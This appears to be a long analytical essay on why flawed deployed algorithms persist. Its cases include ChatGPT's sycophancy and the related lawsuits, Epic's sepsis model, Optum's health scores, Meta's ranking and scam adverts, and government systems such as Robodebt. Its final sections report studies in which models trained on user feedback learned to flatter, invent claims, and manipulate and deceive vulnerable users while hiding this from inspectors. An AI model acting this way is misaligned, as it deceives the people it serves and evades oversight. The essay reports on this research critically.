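OpenAI and outside researchers have measured the effect of these changes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the October update with the August version of GPT-5 on conversations the company selected because models often failed on them. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores chatbots on behaviours linked to delusions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) rates answers to people in distress on a ten-point scale.

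| Source and measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sycophancy score (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5: 0.052 |
| OpenAI: good answers, mental health | GPT-5, August: 27% | GPT-5, October: 92% |
| OpenAI: good answers, suicide and self-harm | GPT-5, August: 77% | GPT-5, October: 91% |
| OpenAI: good answers, emotional reliance | GPT-5, August: 50% | GPT-5, October: 97% |
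| *DelusionEval*: endorsing delusions (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 36.7 | GPT-5.4: 1.2 |
| *DelusionEval*: affirming the user | GPT-4o: 88.6 | GPT-5.4: 61.7 |
| *Empathy Is Not What Changed*: detecting a crisis (higher is better) | GPT-4o: 8.03 | GPT-5-mini: 8.95 |
| *Empathy Is Not What Changed*: safe advice (higher is better) | GPT-4o: 9.79 | GPT-5-mini: 9.28 |

The fall in OpenAI's sycophancy score is encouraging, but some of it was to be expected because the company had trained GPT-5 to do well on this kind of score. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the company also found sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

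Clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated tests showed. In the automated test on mental health conversations, the rate of bad answers fell from 73% for the August version to 8% for the October version, a drop of almost nine-tenths. Clinicians found only 39% fewer bad answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is older than the August version. The two tests used different sets of answers, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so neither figure is precise. Both results suggest a real improvement, but the clinicians' figure is the safer guide to its size.

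Psychiatrists at Stanford University, who ran tests with the non-profit Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it could miss a harmful pattern that built up over a long conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which audited both models, describes one GPT-5 conversation that mostly reinforced a delusion in its first few turns and only later steered the user towards help.

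*DelusionEval* provides the best evidence that the Code Orange did not bring the old problem back, because it tested GPT-5.4, which came out after the memo. Its results also suggest a repair, since related behaviours became rarer too. For example, expressions of romantic interest in the user fell from 50.0 to 21.1, and false suggestions that the model is sentient fell from 45.4 to 13.9. Affirming the user remained common. The older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 18.5 for endorsing delusions, half GPT-4o's score, so OpenAI's models had become worse on this measure before they improved.

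GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but gave slightly less safe advice. In a scenario about panic attacks, its advice score was 7.64, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini showed no loss of empathy in the test, although users had complained that GPT-5 was cold. It is the smaller model that people are switched to when they reach their usage limit, so these scores may not apply to the main GPT-5 model.

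Long conversations remained a weakness. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that new training had improved safe answers by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, the rate before that improvement was at most 67%. The May test must therefore have included harder cases that the October estimate did not cover.

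The May update also dealt with danger signs spread over several conversations. A separate model now writes short notes about serious danger signs in earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time. With the notes, safe answers rose by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often the model still fails.

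### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after weeks of talking to ChatGPT about it. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so the failure that led the company to roll it back cannot have contributed to his death. His parents sued on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that on the same day OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

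Seven more suits followed in November, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a California court grouped several of the cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

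The California cases depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law. If the courts rule that it is a product, the families will have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. Every company that offers a chatbot would then face a higher expected cost for leaving a flaw in place.

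Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. OpenAI says the sycophancy was an accident of training. The A/B results are compatible with both accounts, since a company can produce a flaw by accident and then release the model because it performs well.

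One of the newest cases involves conversations that took place after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports on Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he spoke of suicide. If the allegation is correct, the safer models could still fail badly in a long conversation. OpenAI announced its measures for such conversations about three weeks after his death.

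### Patches and repairs

The table separates the time each company took to stop the visible problem from the time it took to remove the cause. The two versions of GPT-4o have separate rows because OpenAI treated them so differently.

| Failure | Visible problem stopped | Cause removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Within days | Not by May 2023, almost eight years later |
| Tay | After 16 hours | No sign of it; Zo avoided the risky subjects |
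| Zillow Offers | About two weeks after Zillow paused its offers | No; Zillow left the business |
| Gemini's images | Within days | Possibly, after six months |
| GPT-4o, April version | Three to four days after release | Largely, through GPT-5 and later models |
| GPT-4o, March version | More than four months after release | Largely, through GPT-5 and later models |

In the cases that companies corrected quickly, users could prove most of the failures with a screenshot, and Zillow could see its failure in its own accounts. Each company controlled the system and could switch off the faulty part without asking anyone. Once the failures were known, continuing would have harmed the company's finances or reputation more than stopping. These cases are famous partly because the companies acted visibly, so readers cannot infer from them how often other companies with the same incentives do nothing.

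The two versions of GPT-4o allow a closer comparison because the company, the product and the kind of flaw were the same. OpenAI withdrew the April version, which was obviously absurd, and kept the other, whose harm was harder to see. The comparison is imperfect because the April version was also more sycophantic.

The speed of correction depended on technical means as well as motives. OpenAI needed only a saved copy of the previous model to undo the April update, but it needed a way to measure sycophancy before it could train it out of the next model. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI did not have one in its release process until after the rollback.

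## Failures that lasted for years

OpenAI kept a mildly sycophantic model as ChatGPT's default for more than four months. Other companies, and some governments, have left failures in place for years. Two medical algorithms went uncorrected mainly because doctors and patients could not easily see the errors. Facebook's ranking of posts and its sale of adverts to fraudsters both brought in money. In Arkansas, Michigan and Australia, public bodies used faulty systems on people who relied on those bodies for care or income and could not get it elsewhere.

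### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. The model repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on close to 40,000 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552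 sepsis cases, or 67%. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

The two figures differ because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated each one from the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, it might never appear on a bill, and the model would then be counted as correct for not raising an alert. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score may rise only afterwards, and the alert will be correct but useless because the doctor has already acted. A later study led researchers to suspect that other hospital data also reflect what doctors already think, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*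 (2024).

Hospitals had good reason to want an accurate alarm, since federal agencies judge them on how they handle sepsis. But many switch on such tools without testing them on their own patients. Testing takes work because someone has to establish when each patient became septic and what the staff knew at the time.

Another 2021 study, described by Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, also supported Epic, linking the alerts to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition. Outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital's alarm could therefore be much better or worse than Michigan's without the hospital knowing.

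Epic released a new sepsis model in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). If so, the study's publication did not prompt the work, though it may have sped it up. The new model uses the international definition of sepsis. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, but the definition dates from 2016, two years before that model's release.

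The change appears to have improved the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, up from 7–14% with the old one, so most alerts were still false.

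In August 2025, three years after Epic released the improved model, 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original. Each hospital had to decide whether to replace an alarm that already worked and whose mistakes it might never have measured.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so algorithms help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large teaching hospital. Optum developed the product, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.

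The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted each patient's costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients face more obstacles to care. Suppose two people have equally bad diabetes. One sees specialists all year at a cost of $9,000, while the other cannot get time off work for appointments and costs $4,000. An algorithm trained on such records will correctly predict a lower bill for the second person, and the hospital will take that to mean the person needs less help.

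Black patients at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients at the same score. In a simulation that removed this gap, the Black share of qualifying patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual accuracy checks could not reveal the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at each risk score, patients of both races had nearly the same average cost the following year, so the algorithm looked fair on cost. The gap appeared only when they compared how many illnesses the patients had. An industry review of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, had graded them on how well they predicted cost.

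Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
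| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs come from the emergencies and hospital stays that these programmes are meant to prevent. The group chosen by illness accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as the group chosen by total cost. A hospital that cared only about savings would have done better to predict avoidable cost, which would also have selected more Black patients. The flaw probably earned hospitals nothing, but it still lasted.

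The researchers had no ties to the developer and contacted it after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, or 84% lower. They planned to put improvements into a future release, so the 84% reduction applies to a prototype, not to the version hospitals were using.

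In public, Optum was more defensive. It thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to rely on other information too, above all on doctors' expertise. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the developer stressed how accurately the algorithm predicted cost and called on customers to make sure underserved patients received care. The hospital's figures suggest that doctors corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest in each band.

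More than four years later, many of the biased algorithms were still in use, as Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. Some developers were still presenting predictions of cost as predictions of health. Patients couldn't pressure these developers because those who never got a call from a nurse had no way of knowing that an algorithm had ranked healthier people above them.

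### Facebook's ranking of posts

Facebook's own staff measured the harm from its 2018 ranking change within months. That January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family to interact. He presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), cites leaked documents showing that Facebook was also worried because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017.

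The company gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare, then adjusted for how closely people were connected. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two long comments would earn 160 points, while an insulting political post with 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 20 long comments would earn 720.

Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that divisive posts were spreading best. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the change. The same month, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people who don't follow the original author.

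The documents give stronger evidence of what spread on Facebook than of any effect on politics. Company researchers found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshared posts. The complaints from BuzzFeed and the political parties are not neutral evidence, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the parties could use the change to excuse their own conduct. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but the count began in autumn 2017, before the change.

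Facebook fixed part of the problem in spring 2020. It had been boosting posts that long chains of people were likely to share, and it stopped doing this for posts about health and civic matters. Staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it noticeably reduced the interactions that the 2018 formula rewarded. In August 2021, three and a half years after introducing that formula, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

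The losses that managers feared from a fix did not always occur. Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and an employee warned early on that this might favour controversial posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. When Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and violence and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Managers had overestimated G, the profit that a fix would end, and the company had amplified angry posts for about three years.

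Some executives also objected on principle. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reported that Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, considered attempts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". Facebook's 2018 formula already determined which arguments users saw, so cutting the weight of one emoji did not add a new kind of interference, although a company can reasonably worry about making such choices.

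Facebook replied that the change was meant to encourage conversation between friends and family, and that some political divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed (quoted in Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice-president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any ranking system and that a dedicated team worked to limit this. Neither reply explains why the company turned down some of that team's proposals.

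### Adverts for scams

Meta, Facebook's parent company, made far more money from scam adverts. In November and December 2025, Reuters used internal documents to describe the business in articles that won a Pulitzer Prize and appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion plainly suspicious scam adverts a day.

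Meta's software often flagged likely fraud, but the company banned an advertiser only if the software was at least 95% certain. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being a fraudster, about 90 of them would be defrauding people, yet none would be banned. A threshold low enough to remove them would also remove about ten honest businesses, so Meta had some reason for caution. It charged suspected fraudsters higher prices instead, which discouraged some and earned more from the rest.

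Under a limit set out in a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would lose Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million, in the first half of that year. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest adverts by mistake. Adverts for scams and banned goods brought in an estimated 10.1% of revenue, about 67 times the limit.

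Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed these figures or what they implied:

- The 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. Stone did not give a corrected number.
- The 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.
- Tests of the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, so Meta was not profiting from them overall.
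- Users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

The fall in reports is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of scam messages.

Meta's comparison of costs and benefits was similar to the inequality. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the adverts with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The chance of punishment, q, was close to 1, but the penalty was too small to outweigh the revenue. According to a November 2024 document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta did plan to gradually reduce the share of its revenue that came from banned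 adverts, to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have moved faster. In 2024 a team set up for the purpose cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Late that year, after a change of strategy and what one document called "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

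Regulators in Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed all its profits there. It had declined to adopt the same measure worldwide, which it expected to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue.

Taiwan's government says investment scam adverts fell by 96%. Verification probably caused only part of this fall, because Taiwan also scanned adverts with its own AI system and set up a reporting portal. Meta's tests in places that required verification found an immediate fall of up to 29%. Some of the harm also moved to other countries. When Meta blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the adverts more often elsewhere, which recovered much of the revenue.

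Pressure from Japan was less effective. Japanese officials judged Meta by searching its public advert library, so Meta's staff worked out which words the officials searched for and deleted the scams that came up. Stone replied that deleting an advert from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms. That is true, but the deletions fixed only the part of the problem that regulators could see. Japan did not introduce the verification rule that Meta had feared.

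### Public bodies with no sales to lose

Three well-known government systems harmed people for between two and four years, even though public bodies have no shareholders or advertising revenue to protect. This suggests that commercial profit is not the only reason failures last.

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting home-care hours, which officials defended as more consistent. People with disabilities noticed at once that they had lost hours of help with eating, washing and getting out of bed. One wrote to ask the state to switch the algorithm off and return to human assessment, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm*. Nobody could explain to this person why the hours had fallen, which left little to dispute in an appeal. Officials resisted calls to drop the system and abandoned it after three years, once a state court had ruled it invalid. The court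 based its ruling on the state's failure to give the public proper notice of the change, so the judge did not have to decide how many hours anyone needed.

Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared claimants' records with those of their employers and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many claimants no longer checked, and could record a finding of fraud if they didn't reply. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. It stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants had sued. A state review finished in 2017 found that about 85% of roughly 40,000 automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of the findings that involved staff.

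Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June. The calculation assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. To disprove the debt, people had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

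Officials had warnings from the start. The royal commission that reported on Robodebt in 2023 found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have set a precedent, so it could cancel the debts of individuals who appealed and keep sending the same letter to others.

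Budget savings took the place of profit. Australia's 2015 budget included more than A$1 billion in expected savings from the wider crackdown on welfare overpayments. In Michigan, penalties went into a state fund that grew from a few million dollars to more than $150 million in about five years. The incentive in Arkansas is less clear, because the agency may have cared more about consistency than about money, but fewer hours of care still cost it less. G can therefore be large for a public body even when it has nothing to sell. The officials who record the savings may also have left by the time the state has to repay the money.

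Unlike the patients whom Optum's algorithm ranked too low, the victims in these cases knew that something was wrong, but each had to fight alone against an agency that held the records and could keep deducting money during the dispute. A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to a rival, which costs OpenAI a sale, but an Arkansas resident who cannot get out of bed without help has no other Medicaid programme to try. R was therefore zero. Appeal rights were weak, and losing an appeal cost the agency only one person's claim, so q(L + R) stayed low.

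Profit is therefore only one way for a deployer to gain from a failure. The three cases fit a broader version of the theory, in which failures last when the deployer gains money, whether or not it is profit, and the people harmed cannot penalize the deployer. They also suggest that making the harm visible is not enough to get a failure corrected if the people harmed have no power.

### How the failures ended

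| Failure | Began | What challenged it | Main correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | 2018 | Outside study, 2021 | New model, 2022 | Over 100 organisations using the old model in 2025 |
| Cost-based health scores | By 2015 | Outside study, 2019 | Prototype, 2019 | Many biased algorithms in use in 2024 |
| Facebook's ranking | 2018 | Staff from 2018, leak in 2021 | Partial changes, 2020 and 2021 | The boost for reshares on most subjects, at least until 2021 |
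| Meta's scam adverts | By 2022 | Regulators, then a leak in 2025 | Verification where law required it | A target of 5.8% of revenue for 2027 |
| Arkansas care hours | 2016 | Lawsuits | Dropped after three years | Lost care that nobody could give back |
| Michigan's MiDAS | 2013 | Lawsuits, 2015 | End of full automation, 2015 | Refunds and damages, still in dispute in 2022 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Tribunal from 2017, lawsuits in 2019 | End of income averaging, 2019 | Refunds from 2020 |

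Outside researchers were best at finding causes, but they needed unusual access. Wong's team worked at a hospital that used Epic's model, and Obermeyer's team had an algorithm's inputs and scores, along with data on patients' later health. Both developers responded within about a year, but the researchers could not make hospitals change the algorithms they used.

Leaks revealed what managers had known and why they had refused to act, but did not lead to quick repairs. Facebook had made its partial changes to the ranking before Hagey and Horwitz published the documents. Within two months of the first Reuters article on scam adverts, two US senators called for investigations, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta and the European Commission asked it for information. None of this required Meta to change its systems.

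Courts could order a system to stop, and governments backed down when they expected to lose, but getting a ruling was hard. In 2019 Australia's government cancelled the debt of one woman who had sued over Robodebt, which left the judge with nothing to decide. A second woman's case continued. That November, a few days after it stopped relying on averaged income alone, the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. Unlike the tribunal's earlier rulings, this concession undermined hundreds of thousands of similar debts.

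However, a court victory does not compensate everyone. Michigan's claimants sued for damages in 2015, but the state's supreme court did not confirm until 2022 that they could seek money for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

Public inquiries came last. Australia's royal commission reported more than three years after the scheme had stopped. It could compel officials to testify and hand over documents, so it established in detail who had received the early legal advice and what they did with it. Such an inquiry can make future ministers more careful, but protecting the people who received false debts would have required someone to read the 2014 advice and act on it at the time.

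### Whether these cases are typical

These cases may be famous because they lasted. Anyone who looks only at long failures will find reasons why they were long, and may overlook profitable or hidden failures that companies fixed in a week. The seven cases therefore cannot show how often such failures last. To find out, researchers would need to list all the failures that began in a given year, including those that nobody reported, and follow each one.

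This objection applies less to comparisons within a single organisation. Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan, where the fines would have exceeded its profits, but declined to do so in most other places, even though it had the same engineers and knew about the same fraud. Facebook stopped boosting long chains of reshares for health and civic posts, but did not do the same for posts on other subjects because it feared losing engagement. These comparisons suggest that money affected the decisions, though health misinformation also seemed more urgent than most other subjects in spring 2020.

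Some cases break the pattern. Google also sells adverts and could have earned money from fraudsters for as long as Meta did. In 2020 it announced that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, though few countries required this, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Google may have lost less revenue or worried more about its reputation, but the profit from unverified advertisers did not stop it from verifying them. Meta began to check the identity of political advertisers in the United States in 2018, after Russian buyers had posed as Americans in the 2016 election, but those adverts were a small part of its business and the scandal had been enormous.

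Amazon found a hidden failure without outside help. In 2015 its engineers realised that an experimental tool for rating job applicants marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Amazon edited the software to ignore such words, but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways, and disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters made this public in 2018. Rejected applicants could hardly have discovered the bias, so according to the theory Amazon had little to fear from keeping the tool. However, Amazon gave up little by abandoning it, because the company said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

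## Experiments on user feedback and on how far a fix reaches

Case histories rarely isolate a cause. OpenAI changed several things at once in the update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. In an experiment, researchers can train copies of a model that differ in only one respect and compare the results. But experiments don't reproduce the choice a company faces, because the researchers decide what to reward and nobody has to give up revenue to fix a flaw.

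Experiments have tested two assumptions behind iterative correction. The first is that users' reactions help developers identify what needs fixing, though users may reward the flaw instead. The second is that fixing a reported failure also prevents similar ones.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a language model learns from its success with an audience. They trained two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

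Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 invented people. They read two messages about the same item, commented on both and picked one. Rejection fine-tuning then trained the model to produce the majority's choice. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the comments, which could show why a message had worked. Afterwards a larger model, GPT-4o, compared messages with their sources and flagged false or harmful ones.

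| Task | Reported gain | Reported rise in false content | Messages flagged before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% | 2.28% and 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% | 5.70% and 6.97% |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% | 1.66% and 4.79% |

The 6.3% gain means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above an even split. None of the gains are increases in actual sales or votes. The rises in false content are relative to low starting rates. In sales, about three more pitches per thousand misrepresented the product, and on social media about 31 more posts per thousand contained false information. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

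Only the social media figures come from one model trained in one way. The sales row combines Llama's gain under rejection fine-tuning with its rise in misrepresentation under text feedback, and the elections row combines Llama's gain with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The pattern remains when both figures come from the same model and training method. In elections, Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points, and its disinformation rose by 26.2%. In sales, the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often.

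The sales result is also the least certain. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and in two of the checks it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training with text feedback. The whole 14% rise therefore comes from the remaining check. Qwen's social media result is much more certain, since GPT-4o flagged at most 1.76% of posts before training and at least 4.69% after it.

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In the exception, Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose. But on average, election disinformation did not change and encouragement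 of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Persuasion may not explain every increase in misrepresentation. With the first audience, Qwen's sales pitches became at most half a point more successful, but they misrepresented products 40–57% more often, depending on the training method. The extra training itself may have caused some of the errors, regardless of what it rewarded. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two causes.

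The simulated audience predicted people's preferences well. People whom El and Zou asked to compare product descriptions chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But neither the people nor the simulated customers received the watch case. A real buyer who finds that it isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. Their experiment is therefore a better guide to products whose faults buyers cannot detect, such as tax advice, than to watch cases.

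### Flattery that users prefer

People can prefer a harmful answer even when they are talking about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

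The researchers registered their analysis plans and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

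Participants who received approval were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and by 10% in the real ones. The 10% reduction, about half a point on a seven-point scale, is probably the best guide to ordinary use. Approval also made people surer that they were right, by 25% in the real quarrels and by more in the imagined ones. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

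Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

The experiments had no neutral condition because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore measure the difference between approval and disapproval, and criticism may have made some people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. The experiments also recorded people's intentions immediately after they read a reply or finished a conversation. Someone who loses a friend by following a chatbot's advice might think less of the chatbot a month later.

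Even so, the results help to explain why OpenAI's A/B test favoured its flattering update. Users enjoy the approval immediately, while much of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, such as a friend who never gets an apology, who cannot give it a thumbs-down. In the inequality, flattery adds to G, the profit that a fix would end, and puts few sales, R, at risk.

Earlier research had shown the risk of this kind of training signal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36%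 chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The paper appeared about five months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update trained on thumbs-up ratings, but nobody has shown that the model learned to single out vulnerable users.

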